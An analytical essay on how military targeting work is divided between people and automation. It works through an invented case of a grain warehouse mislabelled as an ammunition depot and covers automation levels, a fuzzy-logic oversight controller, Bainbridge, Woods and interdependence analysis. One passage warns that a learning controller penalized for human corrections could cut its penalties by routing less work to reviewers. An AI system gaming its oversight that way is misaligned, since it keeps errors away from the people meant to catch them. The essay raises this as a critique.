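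The first stage is acquiring information. At a low level of automation, a machine points a camera where the operator wants it, and at a high level it filters the images and passes on only some of them. The second stage, analyzing the information, ranges from projecting a truck's course to merging many readings into one result. The third stage is selecting a decision, and the ten levels fit this stage best because they mostly concern options and approval. The fourth stage is carrying out the decision, which in targeting means sending the order and releasing the weapon.

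The three researchers also proposed a procedure in which a designer picks a provisional level of automation for each stage and considers how it would affect the person's workload, awareness, vigilance and skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm its errors would do, adjusts the levels, and goes through the questions again.

### The warehouse at two settings

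The stages and levels form a grid, and a force could place the grain warehouse on it in many ways. Here are two, both with a person in the loop:

| Stage | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire | The satellite delivers its images, and an analyst chooses which to open | Software scans every image and forwards those with detections |
| Analyze | A model boxes six trucks; the analyst works out what the site is | Software matches the trucks to the old folder and labels the site "ammunition depot" |
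| Select | Software lists the aircraft in reach (level 2); the officer decides whether to strike and with what | Software proposes a strike by the nearest aircraft, and the officer approves or refuses (level 5) |
| Carry out | Staff write and send the order | Software sends the order once the officer approves |

At the lower automation setting, the analyst sees trucks at an unlabelled building. To name it, the analyst has to open the folder, where the date of the last review is years old. Seeing that date, the analyst might call someone who knows the port or look for a recent photograph of the street door. The lower setting makes it more likely that somebody reads the date, but a tired analyst might still just copy out the words "ammunition depot".

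At the higher setting, the analyst has nothing to do on this site unless someone asks. The officer gets a finished proposal and has to click twice to see the date.

The lower setting takes more time. If an analyst needed 20 minutes to work out what each site was, the officer's 41 proposals would take almost 14 hours of analysis. A force that wants that much checking has to hire more analysts or strike fewer targets.

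*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) compared two levels of automation at the last stage of targeting. Twelve pilots in a simulator kept an aircraft on course, corrected faults on a panel of lights and gauges, and attacked cubes, spheres and pyramids on the ground. With partial automation, the computer found and identified each target and the pilot released the weapon. With full automation, the computer also released the weapon, and the pilots had to count its correct hits.

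The pilots steered worst when they did everything by hand. But they responded to the lights and gauges faster under partial automation than under full automation, so watching the computer fire seems to have taken more attention than firing. Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release. The result favors level 5 over the levels above it because it suggests a lower workload. It is poor evidence that pilot approval catches mistakes, because the targets were simple shapes and each pilot met only one wrong weapon choice at that setting.

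Bad proposals from software do reach the people who approve them. In a 2025 US Air Force exercise, software matched aircraft and weapons to targets. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, officials were delighted with the results, although the algorithms could still propose bad or nonsensical options. A nonsensical option is easier to refuse than the proposal to bomb the warehouse, which makes sense to anyone who believes the folder.

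### Levels that shift during the work

A level of automation that suits a quiet night may be wrong for the first day of a war. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's failures to designers who fix its type and level in advance. Dynamic allocation instead lets a function move between person and machine, or up and down the scale of automation, during the work. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, treats this as a normal design choice in which the designer decides how much of each function, including targeting, to automate and when.

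The operator can request a change in the level of automation, or the software can suggest or impose one. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* reports an experiment in which people did better at their main task when the computer suggested automation than when it imposed it. They also did better when the automation gathered information than when it made decisions.

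Hancock also warns of "hand-over" difficulties whenever a person takes up, gives up or resumes control. An analyst who gets a function back during a rush must first work out what the software has already done.

Functions can also shift between team members according to trust. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which each member of a team, human or robot, scores the others on capability, predictability and integrity, and updates the scores during the mission. A function may then go to the second most capable member if the others distrust the first. The demonstration is a computer simulation in which four software agents look for a way out of a maze, so nobody has yet shown that the method works with people, let alone in targeting.

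### A controller that assigns the checking

Lowrance and colleagues developed a dynamic scheme for targeting, in which a controller selects the steps a person must verify for each new target. They expect a large war to produce thousands of targets a day. If analysts have to inspect every detection, the detections wait in a queue while the enemy moves or shoots.

The controller takes as inputs the detection model's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The commander sets the risk tolerance with a knob. The designers chose a knob because few commanders could relate the risk they accept to a cutoff in a classifier. They expect a commander to turn it down in a dense city and up when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. The knob therefore serves the same purpose as *w*, the number of missed military sites that count as much as one wrongly passed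 civilian site, but the commander never has to state a figure.

The controller runs on fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories. In an example from Lowrance and colleagues, a risk tolerance of 33 is half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 is half "moderate" and half "high". This avoids a hard cutoff, where one extra point of confidence would move the value entirely from one category to the next.

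Nine rules cover the combinations of low, moderate and high. If confidence and tolerance are both low, human involvement is at its maximum, which counts as 1. If both are moderate, involvement is moderate (0.5), and if both are high, it is at its minimum (0). In the example, four rules apply at once, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The controller multiplies each rule's value by its weight and adds up the results:

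output = 0.25 × (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄)

One of the four values is 0.5, from the rule for two moderate inputs. The other three depend on how the designer fills in the rules, but the output must fall between 0.25 and 0.75 as long as more confidence or more tolerance never leads to more checking. The controller treats that whole range as moderate.

| Output | Oversight | What people do |
|---|---|---|
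| Below 0.25 | Minimum | An officer validates and authorizes the strike; software does every earlier step |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | Moderate | The same, but a person inspects the output if the confidence score or the assessment of risk to friendly forces and civilians misses a strict threshold |
| Above 0.75 | Maximum | A person verifies the output of every step |

Lowrance and colleagues had not tested the design when they presented it at a conference in Orlando in 2022. They included the worked example and listed experiments as future work.

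An obvious test is a case where the model is confident and wrong. A confidence of 94 is "high" on any sensible setting. If the commander has also turned the knob to "high", the output is 0, and the warehouse goes to the officer before any analyst has looked at it. With the knob in the middle, the controller might set oversight to moderate, but that would probably add nothing, because the score and the low estimate of civilian harm both clear the threshold. Only maximum oversight would certainly send the detection to an analyst, who would confirm that there are six trucks at the dock. But the error is in the folder, and neither of the controller's inputs measures the folder's age.

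Confidence scores can also mislead about what the object is. The score comes from the last layer of a neural network, which converts the network's raw outputs into numbers that add up to 1 across the types it was trained to recognize. Lowrance and colleagues note that a classifier trained on exposed targets in summer is likely to make mistakes with half-hidden ones in winter. The score need not fall when the classifier makes these mistakes. Even if the scores match actual accuracy, so that 94 percent of detections that score 94 are correct, 60 of every 1,000 detections with that score that skip the analyst are wrong.

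The design's remaining safeguards are the officer who gives final approval and the analysts who spot-check the raw images. The spot checks are also the only defense against targets the model has missed, since the controller is never told about them. Lowrance and colleagues call the final approval a failsafe, but to keep it from slowing the process, they also want to give more officers the authority to approve and let a busy cell pass targets to another one. If the officer approves from the same screen that the software filled in, the approval may be a weak check on the software.

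They suggest that a later version could learn when to call in a person, with a penalty each time someone has to correct its decision. That could make matters worse, because people can't correct errors in decisions they never review, and the controller could therefore reduce its penalties by sending them less work.

### The quarrel over levels

By 2012 the Pentagon had paid for many studies that defined levels of autonomy for drones and other unmanned vehicles. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, called the effort counterproductive. War on the Rocks, a defense outlet, objects that the levels different writers propose rarely agree.

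Part of the criticism is that Sheridan's levels have been misused. According to the Defense Science Board, Sheridan offered them as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are working together at a given moment in a mission, but program managers turned them into a ladder of development. On that ladder, a vehicle has one level for the whole mission, and each higher level is a more advanced product. A real mission has many functions running at once, and the division of work can differ for each and change from minute to minute. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already addressed part of this problem by giving each stage its own level, and dynamic allocation addresses more of it.

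The other part of the Defense Science Board's criticism is harder to answer. The Board wrote that levels of automation direct attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. Programmers then neglect the displays that would let operators and commanders confirm that the system is doing what they want. The resulting design is brittle, and the military has to add staff to make up for its gaps. The Board thought the Pentagon underused automation, and it still wanted designers to allocate functions explicitly. It proposed doing this separately for each phase of a mission and each rank of user, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, and weighing the effects on performance, staffing and training.

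In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues extend the criticism to adaptive automation and dynamic task allocation, which they argue still use levels of automation to decide who does what. On this view, a controller that moves a function up and down the scale also fails to account for whatever the scale leaves out.

The higher setting in the warehouse example could be built in two ways. In one version, the approval screen shows when an analyst last reviewed the folder, and the officer can send a question to the person who maintains it. In the other, the screen provides neither the date nor a way to ask. Both versions have the same level of automation at all four stages, but only the first gives the officer a fair chance of finding out about the grain. Johnson, Bradshaw and their colleague Paul Feltovich would start from such connections, using a method called interdependence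 analysis.

Defenders of the scale reply that designers need something they can specify. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that the stages and levels remain useful for design, in a simplified or more elaborate form. They have also been useful in research. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* uses them to combine 18 experiments on different machines. Regulators also need something specific, because an inspector can check whether software ever fires without approval but would struggle to check whether people and software "collaborate well".

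Regulation by levels has a mixed record, however. The US car safety regulator sorts automated vehicles by level, and Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan considers the regulator's categories a key example of levels that don't suit their context. He said he never meant his own scale as "a prescription for designing automation". Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels predict much about how a complex system will perform. They recall a 1985 complaint that allocation methods assumed there would be large amounts of data on human performance under the conditions of each new design. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists the further objection that a level does not identify who is responsible for the outcome.

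The defenders are right about limits on authority. A buyer can write a clear rule such as "no higher than level 5 when selecting a strike" into a contract, whatever human control the law eventually requires. But software that follows the rule can still present the grain warehouse as an ammunition depot and offer the officer a button to approve the strike. The contract would also have to require the approval screen to show the review date, and nobody would find that requirement by reading the ten levels.

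## The case that targeting tasks cannot be separated

An analyst writes the review date on the warehouse folder while keeping records, and years later an officer needs it while approving a strike. A designer can assign record-keeping and strike approval sensibly without ever deciding how the date gets from the analyst to the officer. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods built their approach around such connections, and Woods later urged designers to stop asking who does what.

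### From the operator to the joint system

Hollnagel and Woods (1999), in *Cognitive systems engineering*, a reprint of their 1983 paper, wanted to study how people and machines think through a job together. They contrasted this approach with older research on people and machines, which dealt mainly with the physical and physiological side of work. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, recounts that part of the background was research on nuclear power plant operators around the time of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

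Their 2005 book defines a joint cognitive system as a cognitive system, such as a person or an intelligent device, combined with at least one other cognitive system or with the objects and rules it uses in its work. By this definition, an analyst with a folder and a no-strike list is already a joint cognitive system, and so is a whole targeting staff with Maven. The designer therefore has to decide how much of the organization to include.

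Sanderson explains that Woods thinks the parts of cognitive work can't be studied one at a time because agents, their tools and the outside world all shape one another. In the warehouse case, the officer might score well in a classroom test with up-to-date folders, and the model might do well on images of trucks. Nobody could tell from either score that the two of them, with this folder and this port, are about to bomb a grain merchant.

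In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods applied the idea to AI. He described an imaginary computer consultant that asks the user for data and then offers a solution, which the user can accept or override. Its builders have concentrated on making the machine usually right, leaving the user to gather its data and filter out its bad answers. Woods wanted designers to judge how well the user and machine perform together instead. He still considered how to allocate decision tasks between human and machine an open question in the field. His position had hardened by 2002, when Dekker and Woods wrote in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that allocation methods based on substitution cannot bring progress on coordination between people and automation. The case for this view rests on four arguments.

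### Automating one task changes the others

A Fitts list compares how well a person and a machine perform one function, as if the other functions would stay the same whichever of them did it. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, calls this assumption the substitution myth. His premise is that a new machine changes what the people around it do and what they need to know. If so, the comparison describes the system as it was before the machine was introduced.

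Before the foreign force had a detection model, one analyst wrote the folder for another, who could see how old it was. Software now uses the folder to rank the site. Nobody has reassigned record-keeping, but an outdated entry can now do more harm, so the records need more frequent review.

Hollnagel and Dekker cite a case in which anesthetic teams received new technology for monitoring patients during heart surgery. The teams needed an elaborate set-up before each operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Technicians plugged in the cables, labeled each channel, zeroed the sensors and called up one particular window. The teams called the resulting display the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it every time. A list of functions drawn up before the equipment arrived would probably not have included this set-up work.

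Hollnagel and Dekker see this as an instance of a general gap between work as designers imagine it and work as people do it. A targeting analyst might phone a colleague who once lived near the port. No doctrine mentions the call, so no designer would assign it to anyone, and it would disappear if software took over the analyst's job. Hollnagel and Dekker also claim that no system could function without such improvisation, which is too strong for the evidence they give.

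De Winter and Dodou again point to the Fitts list's human column to reject the charge that the list treats machines as simple replacements for people. But a designer can believe that people reason better than machines and still overlook how automated detection affects record-keeping. A better reply is that designers can repeat the comparison after each change, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recommended for levels of automation. This works for side effects that somebody has noticed. In the warehouse case, the force would have had to review its records when it bought a detection model, but nothing in the ratings would have prompted it to do so.

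### Monitoring and taking over

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied automated industrial plants and took some of her examples from cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator mostly has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. She argued that automation takes away what a person needs for both jobs, and concluded that operators are worst prepared when they are needed.

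Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the people monitoring it have no good basis for judging which of its decisions are wrong.

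Taking over from a machine requires skill, knowledge and an understanding of the current situation. Skills decay without practice, and people find it hard to recall knowledge they rarely use. Understanding the situation takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

Jamming or a broken data link could cut analysts off from the targeting software in the middle of a campaign, and they would have to identify sites in raw images again. Those who learned the work before the model arrived could probably manage, but newer analysts might have spent their whole careers confirming the model's yellow boxes. Bainbridge had the same worry in 1983 about plants that relied on former manual operators, because the next generation would lack their skills. A cell as small as the one in the Army's Maven exercises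 would also have too few people to take over the work by hand, however skilled they were.

Her points about monitoring fit targeting less well. An officer with forty proposals to review has plenty to look at, and can check the machine's work without redoing it. Nobody can re-rank thousands of sites by hand, but the officer can compare one proposal with something the software did not use, such as a recent photograph of the street door. Woods distinguished redundant systems, in which the person repeats the machine's work, from diverse ones. A second analyst who reads the same folder adds redundancy and will probably make the same mistake as the first, while someone who knows the port adds diversity.

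Defenders of the Fitts list reply that Fitts's group said all this first. Besides warning about monitoring and lost skill in its 1951 report, the group doubted that people could take over when a machine broke down, because a controller cannot decide well in an emergency without having understood the traffic just before it. The group recommended giving people active jobs. De Winter and Dodou therefore find the later literature on ironies itself ironic. They are right about who came first, and the report shows that people who allocate functions can take these problems seriously. But the warnings are in the text around the list, not in its eleven statements, so a designer who uses only the two columns will miss them.

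Bainbridge did not reject allocation either. She considered the Fitts approach "no longer sufficient", but several of her remedies are decisions about who does what. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practice on a simulator. If a failure can develop within seconds, she argued, the response has to be automatic. If that response cannot be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. A targeting staff could follow her first suggestion by having each analyst identify a few sites per shift with the model's labels hidden. This would take time, but it would maintain the analysts' skill and give the staff an independent check on the model.

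Bainbridge also thought that the most successful automation may need the most operator training, because people rarely have to step in. There was still no formalized training for Maven in early 2026.

### Faster work instead of easier work

The third argument is that new technology will not give anyone more time per decision. It creates spare capacity, but people who run a system under pressure use that capacity to get more out of the system. Woods calls this the law of stretched systems: every system runs at its capacity, and people use any improvement to raise the intensity and tempo of the work.

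Woods takes his main illustration from a 1996 study of the Gulf War by Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner. The study found that much of the equipment was designed to reduce fatigue and simplify tasks, but leaders used it to make operators do more, faster and in more complex ways. Woods replaced the military terms in the passage with general ones and remarked that it could have come from a study of health care or air traffic control.

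Suppose an officer on an eight-hour shift reviews ten proposals that analysts prepared by hand, spending 48 minutes on each. The force then buys software that prepares proposals so well that a basic review takes 12 minutes. With ten proposals, the officer would have 36 more minutes for each, enough to ask who rents the building. If the commander asks for forty proposals, basic reviews fill the whole shift.

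The pace of strikes in the Iran war fits this pattern, but a count of strikes doesn't show whether review time per target fell. In the Army exercises, the savings took the form of a smaller staff, an outcome Woods did not include in his wording of the law.

De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of this kind are relatively immune to scientific scrutiny, and the complaint applies well to this law. A rise in tempo counts as support for it, but if the tempo doesn't rise, a defender can say that the pressure was too low. A force could test the law by recording the minutes of review per proposal before and after it introduces a tool, and a lasting increase would count against the law.

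The law also applies to the designs that critics of allocation propose, which is a more serious difficulty for them. A screen that shows the review date and connects the officer to the analyst would also save time, which a commander could use for more targets. The law therefore supports a limit on how many proposals an officer may review in a shift, rather than one design method over another. A commander might have good reasons to resist the limit, for example if a faster cycle lets the force hit missile launchers before they fire.

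### Judging a target without having looked for it

The fourth argument opposes the formula "perception to machines, judgment to people". To judge a proposal, a person has to know how good the evidence is and what else could explain it. People learn this by searching for the target themselves, so someone who receives only the finished proposal will judge it less well.

Bainbridge gives some support for the second premise. Experienced operators remember their earlier predictions and decisions about the process rather than the raw readings, and they use what they remember to make the next decision. Woods quotes a complaint about circuit-design software that did nearly the whole layout but left five wires unconnected. The engineer was supposed to finish the job, but did not know why the program had placed the parts as it had, and so had to rethink the problem from the beginning. A targeting officer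 who doubts the warehouse proposal is in a similar position, able to approve or reject it but having had no part in the reasoning that produced it.

Woods also drew on studies of university computer advice desks. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for some facts, thought for a while and announced a solution with little explanation. The solution usually solved a problem, but often not the one the user had. In better sessions, the two worked out together what the problem was. The targeting software is like the adviser in the unsatisfactory sessions. It finds a site that looks like a depot and that an aircraft can reach in 18 minutes, but the commander's problem is the enemy's supply of ammunition, and bombing the site will not reduce that supply if it stores grain.

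Woods and Robert Sorkin studied the mathematics of two decision makers in series, in which an automatic detector raises an alert and a person decides whether to believe it. Signal detection theory separates how well a detector can tell two things apart from how readily it says yes. It measures the first as

*d′* = *z*(share of military sites passed) − *z*(share of civilian sites passed),

where *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The machine in the earlier invented test passed 95 percent of the military sites and 10 percent of the civilian ones, so its *d′* is 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93. In a town with 500 sites of each kind, it passes 475 military and 50 civilian sites, and about one proposal in ten is wrong.

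Now suppose the commander wants fewer misses, and an engineer loosens the cutoff until the machine passes 99 percent of the military sites. With the same *d′*, it will also pass about 27 percent of the civilian ones. It then proposes 495 military and 137 civilian sites, so more than one proposal in five is wrong. Because the proposals look the same as before, an officer who has learned from experience how often to reject them will now approve too many, although nobody has changed the officer's job.

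In this example, choosing the best way to do either function requires knowing how the other is set. But that doesn't mean the officer must help with the search, because the engineer could tell the officer about the new cutoff.

Taking part also has drawbacks. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which operators performed worse with computer aid, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. In another, people did better by hand when they controlled a single thing, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Woods himself lists fixation, the tendency to stick to a first assessment, among the known weaknesses of operators. An analyst who has spent a day building the case for an ammunition depot may be the least likely to doubt it, which is a reason to have a board of other people validate targets.

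The second premise is therefore too strong. Some of what the searcher learns can go into the proposal, including the date of the last review, any doubts and the other explanations the analyst considered. The argument still shows that reviewers need this information and a way to ask for more.

### Should designers stop allocating functions?

The critics' position has a strong form, that designers should abandon function allocation, and a weak form, that allocation is not enough. De Winter and Dodou quote Dekker and Woods recommending that "system developers abandon the traditional 'who does what' question", which sounds like the strong claim. The abstract of the quoted article is milder. It rejects methods based on substitution and calls how to make people and machines get along the "more pressing" question, which does not imply that designers should stop asking who does what.

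Engineers have objected to the strong claim on practical grounds. De Winter and Dodou report Gavan Lintern's reply that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously give up a concrete interest in function allocation. Thomas Sheridan pointed out in 2004 that researchers had not yet defined cooperation between people and machines in useful terms. De Winter and Dodou make a similar complaint, that rival theories do not specify what to automate.

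Even a system designed entirely around coordination divides the work in some way at every moment. Programmers have to know whether the software sends the order or waits for the officer.

The four arguments support the weak claim. The first shows that one round of comparisons will miss side effects. The second shows that designers must look at the jobs they leave to people as well as the ones they automate. The third is mainly about workload and has little bearing on allocation. The fourth shows that some functions depend on information from each other. None of them shows that a force could avoid deciding who does what.

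The critics also compare people with machines. Woods proposes Norbert's Contrast, named after the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in which artificial agents are literal-minded and disconnected from the world, while people are sensitive to context and have a stake in the outcome. This is close to a short Fitts list, and like those lists it has become dated as machines have improved. Current language models handle a good deal of context, so the description of artificial agents is much less true than it was in 2002. People still have a stake in the outcome, but that doesn't make them more accurate.

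The dispute was still going in 2026, when Michael Rayo, an associate professor, posted *Can't we pretty please retire the phrase functional allocation?*, an appeal to colleagues in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Rayo (2026) complains that many AI developers treat a level of automation as a goal and as a description of how well a system performs. He thinks the level describes only the most that the machine could do, and gives little indication of whether the machine will do the job acceptably alongside people. He admits that the tidy version of function allocation is not really in the early reports by Fitts and Sheridan, and blames his own field for spreading it.

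Rayo wants designers to plan several arrangements of people and machines, and especially how a system moves between them. A targeting staff might let software name sites on most days and hand the job back to analysts when smoke covers a city. Somebody would have to notice the smoke, and the analysts would need to know which names the software had already assigned. This is a useful addition to function allocation, and Rayo presents it as an addition when he writes that such a design is "not just" a functional allocation. His title goes further than his argument requires. He believes that the phrase "function allocation" itself keeps people from thinking of better designs, but he offers no evidence for this, and designers would still need some name for the decision.

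### Functions that come close to standing alone

If the weak claim is right, the practical question is how much each function depends on the others. A function can nearly stand alone if its inputs are few and explicit, if its users don't need to know how anyone produced the result, and if doing the work teaches people nothing that they need elsewhere. Some parts of targeting come close:

| Task | Why it nearly stands alone | What still connects it to other work |
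|---|---|---|
| Weapon-effects arithmetic | Physics fixes the answer for a given weapon, aim point and type of building | The description of the building comes from the folder |
| Flight time and fuel | The inputs are few and easy to check | The aircraft's position and load must be current |
| Comparing a position with the no-strike list | It is a search with a yes-or-no answer | A site that nobody has listed gives no match |
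| Shooting down a missile about to hit a ship | There is no time for anyone to help | Operators set the limits on speed and angle beforehand |

A Fitts list works well for these tasks. A computer can calculate a blast's reach faster and more reliably than a person, and the officer loses little by not doing the calculation. The estimate of civilian harm is different because it combines the calculation with a claim about who is in the building, and for the grain warehouse that claim is wrong.

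Automating even the arithmetic has some effect on other work. A specialist who must enter the roof type by hand has a reason to look at the building, and could notice the sign over the street door if a photograph shows it. Automatic entry removes that reason. The loss is probably small, and a designer could reasonably accept it.

Identification and the legal check are hard to separate because both depend on records, recent images and local knowledge, and a doubt during either should send someone back to the target folder. Record-keeping is more than storage, which machines do better than people, because its quality depends on whether the people who use the folders report what they find.

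### Bounded autonomy

Jan Maarten Schraagen, a human-factors researcher, has applied similar thinking to autonomous weapons. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* borrows from the economist Herbert Simon, who held that people decide rationally only within the limits of a simplified picture of the world. Schraagen says weapons that select their own targets likewise act independently only within limits that people have set.

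Schraagen separates two ideas that people often confuse when they debate autonomous weapons. Platform autonomy is a weapon's capacity to select and attack targets by itself. Mission autonomy, as he uses the term, is the decision about what the weapon should do and under which constraints, which he reserves for people. The Harpy, a loitering munition, searches an area for enemy radars and dives into one that fits its criteria. Nobody is involved after launch, but people chose the area and wrote the criteria. Hundreds of people may work on targeting for months before a strike, so Schraagen thinks that looking only at the moment of attack is like blaming a nurse for a medication error caused by how the hospital was organized.

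The warehouse case supports him on this point. A missile that flew itself to exactly the right coordinates would have performed perfectly without correcting the mistake, which was already years old. An investigator who treats the whole targeting organization as the unit of analysis, as Hollnagel and Woods would, would examine the folder. Schraagen nevertheless divides the work between people and machines, with the mission on one side and the platform on the other, so his scheme is also evidence that the joint view still needs to allocate tasks.

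His scheme is weaker on what happens after launch. The philosopher Linda Eggert objects that people may still need control after activation, even if they had it before. Schraagen answers that a weapon that departs from its instructions was badly tested and commanders should not use it. This does not cover a weapon that follows instructions that have turned out to be wrong. If someone reads the port's land registry ten minutes into the aircraft's 18-minute flight, the force must call off the attack. It can do so only if the person with the registry can reach the targeting officer and the officer can still reach the pilot.

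## Mapping how people and machines depend on each other

A designer who accepts that allocation is not enough must also find the connections that a list of assignments leaves out. Finding them is easy in the grain warehouse case because the reader already knows what went wrong. A designer working before the war would need a method that finds them without knowing which building will cause problems.

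The most detailed method comes from robotics. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes interdependence analysis, a way to work out on paper where each member of a team needs or could benefit from another's help. Johnson and colleagues wanted a method that engineers could build from, because research on teamwork had mostly offered lists of good qualities, such as clear roles and effective communication, that nobody can program directly.

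### Rating who can do a task and who can help

As in most methods, the designer first breaks the job into tasks. The designer then lists the capacities each task requires, which are the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources a person or machine would need to do it alone. Time counts as a resource, so an analyst who can recognize any truck but has two minutes for 300 images lacks the capacity to search them.

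Next, the designer writes down the ways the team could share each task. In each of these, one party performs the task and the others are possible helpers. Every party gets a color, which means one thing for a performer and another for a helper:

| Color | Performer | Helper |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the result more reliable |
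| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Has to help, or the task fails |
| Red | Has none of the capacity | Cannot help |

An orange helper marks what Johnson and colleagues call hard interdependence, where the task requires help. Yellow and green helpers mark soft interdependence, where help is optional but useful, such as telling a colleague that it has started to rain. They believe good teams often differ from great ones in how they handle soft interdependence, though they offer this as an observation, not a measurement.

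The method still relies on comparisons of ability. A set of performer ratings is much like a Fitts list with four grades, and somebody has to fill it in from the same evidence. The method adds helper ratings because the party that is less able to do a task can still help with it.

### From help to requirements

Each kind of help the designer chooses to support leads to three types of requirement. Observability means one party can see what the other is doing and what information it has. Predictability means one party can foresee the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means one party can change what the other does, by an order, a suggestion or a warning. All three apply in both directions, so software may also need a way to warn a person.

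Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a mobile robot from T. W. Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one, while a person looking at a picture usually could. The person had to see the obstacle (observability), the robot had to ask whenever it was unsure (predictability), and the answer had to change the robot's path (directability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a photograph and a yes-or-no question.

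If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself. That default is reasonable for a robot facing rocks. A targeting system also needs a default, and when a site is doubtful, the default should presumably be to wait.

Under this scheme, Johnson and colleagues want just enough information to support the help that the designer has chosen, because an officer with too much on the screen may miss the important line.

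### The warehouse as a table

Suppose a designer in the foreign force does the analysis before the war, for any building the software might propose. The table shows one way to share each task, with invented ratings.

| Task | Capacities it takes | Performer | Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the building and the activity around it | Recent images; recognizing buildings and vehicles | Software: yellow (some labels are wrong) | Analyst: yellow (can correct labels) |
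| Match it to a record | Exact coordinates; access to the database | Software: green | Analyst: red (has no better coordinates) |
| Date the record and judge whether it still holds | The date of the last review; newer evidence about the building's use | Software: orange (has the date, but no newer evidence) | Analyst: orange (can get newer evidence) |
| Notice signs of civilian use | A view from the street, a lease, or someone who knows the place | Analyst: yellow (can find out, but may not think of looking) | Software: yellow (can point out old entries and fetch photographs) |
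| Stop the strike | A reason for doubt; authority; a working link to the pilot | Officer: orange (has the authority and the link, but not the reason) | Analyst: orange (has the reason, but not the authority) |

Four of the five rows call for help, and the designer turns each of them into requirements:

| Task | Observability | Predictability | Directability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The analyst can open the image behind any label | The software sends every label below a set score to an analyst | A corrected label changes the site's ranking |
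| Date the record | The date of the last review appears beside the match, on the officer's screen as well | The software asks for a new review whenever an entry is older than a set limit | An analyst can mark the entry as doubtful in the database, which holds back any proposal based on it |
| Notice civilian use | The screen lists the sources behind the label, so the analyst can see that all of them are overhead images | The officer knows when to expect an answer | The officer can send the analyst a question about the site |
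| Stop the strike | The analyst can see that an aircraft is on its way | Everyone knows the last minute at which the pilot can turn back | The analyst can reach the officer, and the officer can reach the pilot |

A comparison of abilities would only have assigned each task to software or people, with software storing the date and analysts finding fresh evidence. A careful designer could still add the date to the officer's screen and give the analyst a way to record doubts in the database, but the procedure doesn't require either.

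The analysis can also miss errors, as the second row shows. The match is green because the software does that task perfectly, yet this step labels a grain store "ammunition depot". If the designer had forgotten to list dating the record as a task, the table would have shown green and given no warning. Hancock and Scallen's complaint that designers never know enough to describe every task applies here too. Listing capacities gives some protection, because a designer who writes down what it takes to rely on a record is fairly likely to think of its age.

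The last step is to check how each new feature affects the rest of the team. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who gets a guide dog. The dog helps the person find the way, but the person now needs a means of telling the dog where to go. Similarly, software that holds back old entries makes the officer wait for an analyst. If 12 of the officer's 41 proposals rest on old entries and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take four hours. A commander who finds that too slow might raise the age limit.

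The designer also has to decide which date to show. A database that copies records from another may stamp each one with the date of the copy, which would make the nine-year-old folder look new. The useful date is when a person last checked the entry against evidence.

### A trial with a simulated robot

Johnson and colleagues used their method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Twenty-six teams from eight countries operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, drive a car, and attach a hose to a spigot. To encourage teams to make the robot autonomous, DARPA delayed every signal by at least half a second and rewarded teams for sending little data. Johnson's team accepted a lower score for data use so that the robot and its operator could work together more closely.

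The team used its table for the hose task to settle several design questions. The operator could recognize the hose easily, so the team never wrote software for that. The operator dragged a virtual hose onto a 3D model of the scene, and the robot planned its steps from that marker. Because of the delay, an operator could do little to keep the robot upright, so the team put a lot of effort into making it walk reliably without help.

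The most useful evidence is a mistake the team made and corrected. They recorded a successful grasp of the hose as a script for the robot to replay by itself. The robot had no way to verify its grip, and the script had removed the operator's chance to check it. After many failures, the team let the operator play the script one step at a time and see each movement in advance, but a bad step still meant abandoning the script and writing a new one. The final version let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. In the contest, the team used about ten scripts per run, and half of them ran without intervention. Eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the operator recovered from all eight.

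The team also kept the older, clumsier control for moving the arm one joint at a time. The operator used it for only 1 percent of arm commands, but three of the five hose runs would have failed without it. A designer who looked only at how often people used each control would probably have removed it.

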